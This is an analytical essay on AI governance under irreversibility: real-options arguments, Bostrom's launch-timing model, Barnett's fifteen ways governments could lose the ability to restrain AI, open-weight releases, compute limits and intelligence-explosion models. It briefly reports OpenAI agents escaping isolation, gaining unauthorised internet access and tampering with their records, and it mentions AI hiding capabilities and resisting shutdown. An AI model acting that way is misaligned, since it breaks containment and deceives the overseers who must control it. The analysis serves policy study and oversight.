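Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, uses the same theory to argue against legislation. In finance, a *real option* is a firm's right, but not obligation, to invest later. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) reasons that regulators hold a similar right, since they can act now or wait to use their authority until they understand the problem. By this reasoning, a bill should improve on the present situation by enough to make up for losing the better-informed bill that a legislature might have written later.

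Rinehart expects the objection that AI is moving too fast for this. He answers that the United States already has, by his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection law, product recalls and court cases. He holds that detection matters more than prevention for existential risk.

That last claim holds only if something can still be done after detection. Financial options expire on a date the investor has to know. Rinehart's regulator has no such date and waits as if the right to act will be worth as much in five years as it is today. This is roughly true for a biased hiring tool, since a court can order the firm to stop using it and compensate the applicants. But if thousands of people have already copied a dangerous model, the option to act may have expired on the day the model was released.

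Waiting also differs from preventing others from acting. The proposed ban on state AI laws would have removed options that legislatures now have, so an argument for keeping options open counts against the ban. In Rinehart's favour, Winter and Bullock agree that regulation is harder to change than people expect, so a bad law may be permanent in practice.

Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, apply real options analysis to AI regulation. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly for AI because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and some of the possible harms are nearly existential. They recommend that policymakers err on the side of caution, but treat each regulation as an investment that they can later delay, expand, revise or abandon. This requires monitoring and a willingness to reopen decisions.

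Both sides accept option theory but disagree about which commitment is harder to undo. Rinehart sees the law as the main source of lock-in, while Gibson and Tang treat the law as adjustable. A legislature can influence which view is right by giving a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless someone makes the case for renewing it. Letting the rule lapse would not recover what firms had already spent on compliance or bring back products they had abandoned.

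### When the two mistakes are equally bad

A regulator can block a harmless technology or permit a harmful one. Suppose the technology is harmful with probability p. Blocking a harmless one costs a at first, and with probability s the rule outlives its purpose and costs a further A. Permitting a harmful one costs b at first, and with probability q nobody can undo the harm, which costs a further B. The regulator should block the technology if

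p(b + qB) > (1 − p)(a + sA).

In an example with a 20 per cent chance of harm, each side has an initial cost of 1 and a further cost of 10 if the mistake becomes permanent. If the rule and the harm each have an even chance of becoming permanent, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 4.8, so the regulator should permit the technology. If any harm is instead certain to be permanent, and an expiry date reduces the chance that the rule becomes permanent to 10 per cent, the left side rises to 2.2 and the right side falls to 1.6. The regulator should then block the technology, even though only the difficulty of undoing each mistake has changed. The symmetry objection is therefore right that s and A belong in the calculation, but it gives no reason to think the two sides will balance.

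Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, makes a similar comparison in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), on whether governments can follow both principles at once. Industry groups have promoted the innovation principle in the European Union since 2013. In its mild form, it means officials should assess how any new rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the mild versions of the two principles are compatible, because together they require officials to consider the harm from regulating too little and from regulating too much. The strong versions conflict, because the strong precautionary principle requires proof that a technology is harmless, while the strong innovation principle never allows speculative harms to hold back a concrete benefit, and supporters of each refuse to trade away the value it protects.

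Kaivanto models the decision with signal detection theory, a method for drawing a line between two groups whose test scores overlap. In the simplest case, harmless technologies score 0 on average and harmful ones score d′, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average. A higher d′ means the test tells them apart better. The regulator should block anything that scores above

(ln R)/d′ + d′/2,

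where R is the expected cost of wrongly blocking divided by the expected cost of wrongly permitting. In the terms used above, R is the right side of the inequality divided by the left. When R is very small, the line drops so low that practically every score leads to a ban, and there is no reason to wait for the test. When R is very large, the same reasoning favours immediate permission. In between, Kaivanto recommends that regulators wait and monitor.

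The width of that middle range depends on how good the test is. In the table, the regulator decides at once if the test would confirm the decision at least 99 times in 100, whether or not the technology is harmful.

| How well the test distinguishes (d′) | Block at once if R is below | Permit at once if R is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (barely) | 1/1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 (moderately) | 1/17 | 17 |
| 2 (well) | 1/770 | 770 |

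With a moderately good test and a 10 per cent chance of harm, an immediate ban makes sense only if permitting a harmful technology is about 150 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Such a ratio is implausible for most products but easy to reach if the harm is human extinction. With a poor test, waiting for evidence is almost never the best choice, because the evidence cannot settle the matter. Anyone who says that governments should wait for better evidence on AI therefore needs to say what evidence they expect and how much it would reveal. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust science act as if the test could not tell harmful technologies from harmless ones (d′ = 0). Each camp then decides according to its own view of how bad each mistake would be, which leads to polarisation.

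He sees regulatory sandboxes, where firms test a product on a limited scale under supervision, as a way to keep R in the middle range while everyone learns. He thinks they suit particular applications of large AI models but not the general-purpose models themselves.

Real policy choices also involve more than two options. In a dispute over offshore drilling, the Center for Progressive Reform objects in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that opponents of precaution talk as if every option carried equivalent risks. Replacing drilling with nuclear power would bring dangers of its own, but conserving energy could replace many of the wells with no appreciable risk. Reporting duties and government testing are attempts to find a similarly low-risk option for AI. Their proponents still have to show that these measures have as few drawbacks as claimed.

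### Lives lost to delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of human extinction, has since made an unusually explicit case that delay is harmful. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. If a well-designed superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, some of them would die only because it came too late, and those deaths would be irreversible.

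His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If ageing stopped and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. An immediate launch therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

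Governments and companies can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate after a successful launch and r the rate at which the risk of catastrophe falls. According to Bostrom's equations, people should launch when the risk has come down to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, so r is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, people should launch when the risk reaches 19 per cent. The table lists the waiting times from his formula.

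| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

These short waits depend heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent of people a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the people alive. Most people will die decades from now, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. With the actual death rate, and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6 per cent. If it starts at 20 per cent, that takes roughly a decade instead of eight months. The 97 per cent figure is unaffected, because it depends only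 on life expectancy.

Bostrom adds that discounting the future usually lengthens the wait, and that a better quality of life afterwards shortens it. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off also shortens it, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. If medicine were about to slow ageing without superintelligence, he accepts that a wait of 50 years might make sense.

The most important assumption is that only people alive today count. For someone who also counts future generations, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year (m₀ = 0.001 and m₁ = 0), the formula puts the launch at the point where the risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, that takes 38 years, compared with nine in the table. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that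 very long delays can be best on such a view if they reduce existential risk. According to the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the paper leaves out factors needed to choose a date all things considered.

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this warning inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to retreat, since Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom's stated limits answer the charge that he is recommending a launch date, but not the objection about consent, which his own analysis strengthens. If a dying patient and a healthy student have good reason to choose different dates, whoever picks the date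 imposes a risk on one for the sake of the other.

Deaths during a pause are permanent, but the survivors can end the pause at any time, whereas a launch that kills everyone leaves nobody to decide anything. This difference favours waiting, unless the pause itself becomes permanent.

Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that a pause in AI development could become permanent. He argues that a pause by the leading developer ends when a rival catches up, while a government moratorium can last longer, and an international ban might never end because development could not continue anywhere else. The features that make a pause effective also make it hard to end. He lists other ways a pause could backfire. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military, or chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends.

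Bostrom prefers to move quickly until AI systems are capable enough to become superintelligent, then pause for months or a few years before deploying them fully. He expects safety research to progress fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the real system. The plan works only if somebody can stop at that moment, and Bostrom admits that competition gives a leading developer little room to stop alone. A government that wanted the late pause would have to prepare for it early. Bostrom's argument for speed therefore gives some support to Winter and Bullock's argument for building capacity, and to Barnett's fear that the ability to restrain AI may disappear before anyone uses it.

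### Whether talk of thresholds distorts policy

Another group of critics rejects the premise of the discussion, arguing that warnings about thresholds present AI as something that develops by itself. They say this leads people to see only a few drastic responses and to neglect the harm that AI already does through surveillance, biased decisions and poor working conditions. The title of a 2025 journal article, *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, sums up the complaint. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

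Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for this picture in three manifestos, each chosen to represent one camp. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, warns of extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, calls for faster technological growth. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) puts the needs of marginalised communities first. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined each text's vision of the future, its view of society, the role it gives science, and how much it leaves to human choice.

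Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their own remedies. The Institute foresees extinction without a global "off switch", Andreessen foresees prosperity as long as governments stay out of the way, and DAIR foresees deepening inequality unless communities resist. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories narrow the range of policies that governments consider.

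Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading shows that writers who disagree about almost everything can share a way of arguing. It is much weaker evidence that this way of arguing distorts policy. One text cannot represent a whole movement, and they call their study a snapshot. They say they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. They also did not set out to measure what readers do after seeing such texts, which would require experiments.

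The charge of determinism is also very broad. A doctor who warns that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics is not a fatalist, because the point of the warning is that treatment works. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls for international action, which would be pointless if the institute believed the outcome was fixed. DAIR rejects the idea that technology follows a set path, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev classify it as deterministic too. By this standard, almost any urgent call for action would be deterministic. The label fits better when a writer says that a development will happen whatever anyone does, as some arguments for racing and for resignation do. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable.

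The study's examples from government give the distraction claim mixed support. A 2023 American executive order tied duties to the amount of computation used in training, and Oldenburg and Papyshev think this left out economic and social harm. But they also describe the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as studying both loss of control and nearer problems such as bias and misuse. A government can apparently do both if it has enough staff. Otherwise it has to choose, and dramatic warnings may well determine what it works on.

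Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a fuller alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods even when the technology improves quickly. They think people are unlikely to lose control in a single moment and will have many chances to correct mistakes. They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. They also warn that drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for instance by concentrating power. This is a version of the symmetry objection that treats a sudden threshold as very unlikely.

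People who take loss of control seriously reply that the dispute is over this probability. Winter and Bullock observe that the case for leaving AI to the market usually depends on doubts about how capable AI will become, whether or not its advocates say so. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would also offer limited protection if AI companies adopted it early. Winter and Bullock report that engineers at some AI companies say current systems write most of the code for the next generation. A model can also be dangerous without spreading through the economy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, according to reports that Winter and Bullock cite. They add that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

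Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has criticised some of those who warn of catastrophe for using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. Häggström responds by asking how else anyone should discuss Amodei's own forecast of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks Amodei may be right that neat theories about AI behaviour often fail, but asks why they would fail in humanity's favour. He also points to growing evidence that AI systems can detect something about their situation, which might allow a dangerous one to hide its capabilities. If so, regulators who wait for visible harm could miss the threshold even if they were watching for it.

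The two camps disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to replace fixed risk categories with continuous monitoring, and to reclassify AI systems according to how they perform in use. Winter and Bullock, who start from the possibility of a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, also want constant reporting and definitions that an agency can revise. A regulator could use the same inspectors and incident reports to investigate a biased welfare system and a model that evades its safeguards. The two camps would still disagree about whether to stop a developer before any harm has appeared, because only one of them expects harms that nobody could repair.

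## Technical analyses of which steps in AI development cannot be undone

Whether anyone could repair a mistake in AI development depends partly on technical factors, including how easily people can copy a model, how many chips they need to train one, and how much of the research AI systems can do themselves. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines these factors to find out how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

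### The restraint Barnett wants to keep possible

His analysis assumes that governments would ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres and check that nobody there was training a forbidden model. They would also track new chips from the factory to those data centres. Rival states would verify each other's compliance. Governments would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or lets developers train a model across many small sites, because either would help someone get round the limit.

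People could keep using existing models, which makes the system less burdensome. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a few. To control how people use a dangerous model, a government would have to watch even small clusters, so Barnett wants governments to stop anyone from training such models. He defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either.

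Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments that would settle for legal liability or company reports. A country that lost the option he describes could therefore still regulate AI in other ways, but it could no longer stop dangerous training everywhere with high confidence.

### Fifteen ways to lose it

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would weaken or break this system, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

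| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | more efficient training methods; a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release or theft of such a model; the release of AI systems that can keep themselves running |
| Difficult to reverse | existing chips that nobody can track; new chip production that nobody can track; training across many small sites; failure of the limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a more divided world, or war between the major powers |
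| Reversible | tricks that defeat the monitoring of chips; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; states' unwillingness to punish violations |

Everything in the top row is information or depends on it. A more efficient training method is an idea that researchers know, and a model is a file, so neither disappears when a government changes its policy. The middle row is mostly physical things, habits and alliances, which governments could change with great difficulty. The bottom row is mostly choices. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other and still agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties.

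A reversible failure can lead to an irreversible one, so the ratings do not show which developments deserve most attention. Barnett also charts which developments could cause or worsen others. In his chart, eight of the other fourteen developments could lead directly to the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. One of the eight is a refusal to accept inspections. A new government could reverse that refusal within weeks, but if a dangerous model had been trained in the meantime, the training could not be undone.

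### Acting early without a visible threshold

Barnett concedes that he cannot identify a clear point of no return for any of these developments and concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for clearer signs.

That conclusion requires more than ignorance. Suppose a government values the ability to restrain AI at W. Let z be the chance that it has already lost that ability, h the chance that it will lose it this year if it hasn't yet, and e the share of this year's risk that early measures would remove. Starting now instead of next year is worthwhile if

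(1 − z) × h × e × W

exceeds the cost of a year's measures. If W is 100, h is 10 per cent, the government certainly still has the option and the measures work perfectly, it should pay up to 10. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it is already too late, and the measures would remove only half the risk, it should pay no more than 3.5.

Two people who know equally little about the threshold can choose very different values for this formula. Someone who thinks it is decades away will set h near zero, someone who thinks it has passed will set z near one, and both will consider the measures a waste of money. Barnett therefore needs evidence that the loss could come soon. He points to the spread of chips through smuggling and legal sales, published research on training across small sites, and companies racing to automate their own research. These trends make an early loss plausible, but he does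 not use them to estimate its probability.

The lack of warning signs helps Barnett's case in one respect. In the dam example, waiting is worthwhile because the government learns something before it decides. If no sign is coming, a year's delay saves only a year's costs. But the same lack makes the option to impose a ban less valuable, because a government that cannot recognise the danger will not know when to impose one. Barnett admits that test results translate poorly into levels of risk, which makes it hard to draw red lines. His proposal that developers report what their systems can do is therefore the most important, since the other measures are of little use to a government that does not know when to use them.

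For some of the fifteen developments, early action is justified even without a hidden threshold. For example, every shipment of untracked chips makes a later search longer and more expensive. Steadily rising costs are a good reason to start soon, but a government that starts a year late will pay more without losing everything.

### Releasing a model's weights

Releasing a model's trained parameters, or *weights*, comes closest to being strictly irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and downloads in a little over two hours on a gigabit connection. If a developer shares the weights with a limited group, the authorities might be able to stop further spread, but Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

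The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), which advises the US president on communications policy, considered this problem in a report on powerful models with widely available weights. It weighed three options: restrict such releases, monitor them and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. It chose monitoring, finding too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out later.

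NTIA warned that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, removing it may be impossible, so restrictions work best before release. But it also argued that a ban would stop researchers and regulators from learning about the technology. They would learn from open models in use, but an open release cannot be limited to a trial. NTIA proposed learning instead from closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. Since open models tend to acquire the same abilities later, officials could study a closed model, compare its risks with limits set in advance, and act before an open equivalent appeared. NTIA called the time between the closed model's release and the open equivalent's the "policymaking runway".

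The plan depended on monitoring the risks and responding to them effectively, but NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet do so for many of them. NTIA also warned in its report that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after a model with the relevant abilities existed. President Biden had commissioned the report in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

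Later measurements estimate how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, compared with three in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. Under a stricter test, in which the open model had to score higher than the older closed one, the gap was six months. Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best closed models.

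In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it trailed closed models by four to seven months in its ability to attack computer systems. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for such attacks when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. The methods differ too much to show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but every estimate is under a year.

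If open models trail closed ones by six or seven months, a government alarmed by Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had until October or November before anyone could download a similar model. That is enough time to use an existing legal power, but not to create one through a process like the European Union's, which took over three years. American law would also have limited reach, because the leading open models in these comparisons come from China. NTIA recognised in 2024 that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries.

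The short gap also weakens the argument that any particular release is a point of no return. If a comparable open model will appear within six months, keeping one model's weights private delays open access to its capabilities by at most six months. That delay may be valuable if defenders use it, but access stays restricted only if every developer who reaches that level keeps its weights private.

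An irreversible release does not make all the resulting harm irreversible. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Nobody can now take that ability away from the people who have the model, but Firefox's developers can still shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. NTIA made a similar point about physical weapons, since governments can restrict the materials needed to make them.

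Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that such systems can fend off millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. How quickly defenders can adapt probably matters more here than whether anyone can recall the weights.

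### Cheaper training and scattered chips

The speed at which a limit on training computation erodes is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold saving each year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that training efficiency doubles about every four and a half months, or 6.3-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. The table shows how long it would be before a smaller cluster, using chips no better than today's, could train the same model in the same time.

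| Chips needed | 3-fold saving a year | 6.3-fold saving a year | 60-fold saving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 6.3 years | 3.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 10.5 years | 6.2 years | 2.8 years |

A legislature can keep lowering the limit, but each reduction brings more computers under surveillance. Training across many small sites would add to the problem, because a developer could combine clusters that are each too small to be monitored. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic pattern this training produces. If a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model, he thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible.

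The decline could be slower than the table implies. Researchers measured past savings while developers were also using much more computation, and some methods save a lot only in large runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high levels of computation but relatively small ones at low levels. A developer limited to 100 chips might therefore progress more slowly than these rates suggest. A ban on large runs could also slow the discovery of new methods if researchers need large experiments to find them.

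Other simple measures of a model become outdated in the same way. The 2023 executive order covered models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters. By July 2024, NTIA could point to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with only 8 billion parameters that beat a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of tests. Of the two, the order's definition covered only the larger, weaker model.

Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. A government that failed to prevent the training of a dangerous model would therefore soon have to watch ordinary computers to control its use, even if nobody could train such a model at home.

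Chips are easier to control than the ideas. Most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A small number of factories make almost all the advanced chips, using memory and machinery from a handful of suppliers, and new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett therefore thinks it is much easier to track new chips than to find those that companies have already sold. He thinks a wide spread of chips might be effectively irreversible, but governments with enough political support could still deal with large numbers of chips in a few hidden facilities.

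If governments tracked all new production, the untracked chips would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year, as they aged and newer chips outperformed them. More efficient training has the opposite effect, because it lets old chips do more. A compute limit therefore becomes less effective gradually, and governments can slow that decline with chip controls, though these don't remove researchers' knowledge of better training methods.

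### Automated AI research

Limits on research are designed for research done by people. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the most powerful AI, so inspectors could interview them regularly and might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. AI systems doing the same work would be harder to track, and they could improve training methods while running on permitted chips.

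Chan and colleagues examine whether such systems could set off an *intelligence explosion*, in which years of progress take months or less. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The argument starts from a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that leads to better AI systems, which then do more and better research. The paper focuses on software because companies can put better software to work almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

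Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Current AI systems produce about half a million tokens on a research task that would take a person a day. If a system as good as an expert used the same number, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be ten times too high or too low.

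More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that the size of the AI workforce is proportional to A. Doubling A doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. But the remaining problems become harder, which divides progress by 2^β. The growth rate of A is therefore proportional to

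A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, stays at a constant rate if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research to estimate r, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Their average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of A would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling took four and a half months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. By the same arithmetic, nine doublings would take 40 months if r were 1, and more than six years if it were 0.8.

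The data do not rule out those slower paths. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for r extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, which may make software research look more productive than it was. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

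The 17-month path also has to allow for training time. Training runs at the leading companies can last three months or more, but on this path the third doubling would take less than three months and the ninth about 16 days. Developers would have to shorten their training runs or keep improving a model without starting again. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far they can go.

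In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines how long each cycle of AI self-improvement takes. He shows that AI capabilities cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the cycle time quickly approaches zero. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Progress could therefore fall well short of the most extreme forecasts and still be too fast for a legislature to keep up with.

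Computing power could be a tighter constraint. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, though it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. This also affects Barnett's plan, because if AI systems doing research needed large clusters for their experiments, governments could still hold them back by monitoring chips.

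A related economic model, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, adds a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research. Chan and colleagues cite its finding that rapid automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks those are.

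So far, the automation of AI development has advanced faster than its effect on the pace of progress. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of Anthropic's research and development that its model Claude "leads", which means completing the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Yet the company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of development.

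These two findings are compatible. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the pace would require AI to do half the work, and a tenfold increase would require 90 per cent. This calculation leaves out the help AI gives with the remaining tasks and the time people spend checking its work, but it shows why the index could rise for some time with little visible effect, and why most of the acceleration might then come near the end. A regulator who waited for the pace to double before acting might have little time left.

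Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. In their models, this depends on the product of the strengths of the links in a feedback loop. For example, if a 1 per cent improvement in AI yields 0.5 per cent more research, and 1 per cent more research yields a further 0.8 per cent improvement in AI, the product is 0.4. An initial improvement of 10 per cent then leads to another of 4 per cent, then 1.6 per cent, and the effect dies away. With a product above 1, each improvement would be larger than the last. In a rough calibration, they find that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

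In a note published by the AI testing organisation METR (2026), two of these economists warn that people use the term "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses. It has already begun if it means that AI contributes to building better AI, but the calibration indicates that it has not if it means a self-sustaining acceleration. A claim that the world has crossed this threshold is therefore hard to assess until the speaker says which meaning they intend.

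In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, in a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. These are personal judgments about systems that do not yet exist. GPT-6, one of the most capable current models, still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete.

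A self-sustaining acceleration would be a tipping point, but not necessarily an irreversible one. The AI systems doing the research would run in data centres, and operators could switch them off as long as they kept control. The change would become irreversible if copies of the systems spread beyond the operators' reach, if the systems could prevent a shutdown, or if they produced something else that nobody could take back. The July incident at Hugging Face shows that containment can fail. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated their actions, gained access to the internet without permission and tried to tamper with their own records. Chan and colleagues think more capable AI systems might form networks that survive outside their operators' computers.

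They want governments to prepare ways of pausing particular research workloads, to consider limits on how much capabilities can rise in a given period, and to require that some systems run only on isolated networks. They would set up these measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because normal lawmaking would be too slow. This resembles the if-then rules in *Radical Optionality*, which Winter also co-wrote. The approach also makes automated research a better candidate for early preparation than for an immediate ban, since companies can already measure and report some of the warning signs.

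Barnett would let people go on using existing AI systems because he regards none of them as catastrophically dangerous. But his definition of such systems includes any that could substantially help to develop a dangerous one. A model that leads a quarter of its developer's research may already come close to meeting that definition, and whether it does depends on how one reads "substantially". If it does, a development that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse has already happened, and governments would need to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

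### Political will that comes back

Technical controls work only if governments are willing to use them. Some writers on AI risk distinguish a *hard* point of no return, when AI systems can stop people from switching them off, from a *soft* one, when people could switch them off but no longer want to. By the soft point, the economy, the armed forces or personal relationships might depend on AI. In a small example of this, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers because people were fond of it.

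A serious objection to the idea of a soft point of no return is that political will comes and goes. Mass unemployment could bring opponents of AI to power in a democracy. A Chinese leader convinced of the danger could change policy without an election. Defenders of the idea answer that AI companies and their allies might gain so much influence that nobody could still act independently. That is possible, but it is a prediction about politics, and Barnett rates the companies' influence as reversible.

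A better reply is that other changes can become irreversible while political will is absent. Suppose governments lose interest in restraint for five years and then regain it. At the slowest rate of improvement in training, they would need a compute limit 243 times lower than the one they could have set at the start. At the 6.3-fold annual rate, the limit would need to be about 10,000 times lower. Any dangerous weights released in the meantime would still be in circulation.

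*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore recommends building now the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development, so that governments can use them if they decide on a halt. Building them also requires political will, but registering chips and negotiating inspections require much less than a halt would.

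## Models of social tipping points caused by AI

Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among the developments that would be difficult to reverse. No single event would cause this dependence, but several researchers argue that society could pass a threshold as people hand over one task after another until they can no longer take the work back. Some of these researchers have written equations to show where the threshold lies.

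### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument, without a formal model, that AI could cause an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence even if no AI system seizes power. People influence the economy, culture and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need them. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens, even though people can still vote. These effects can reinforce one another, because economic power shapes political decisions and public opinion, which in turn affect the economy.

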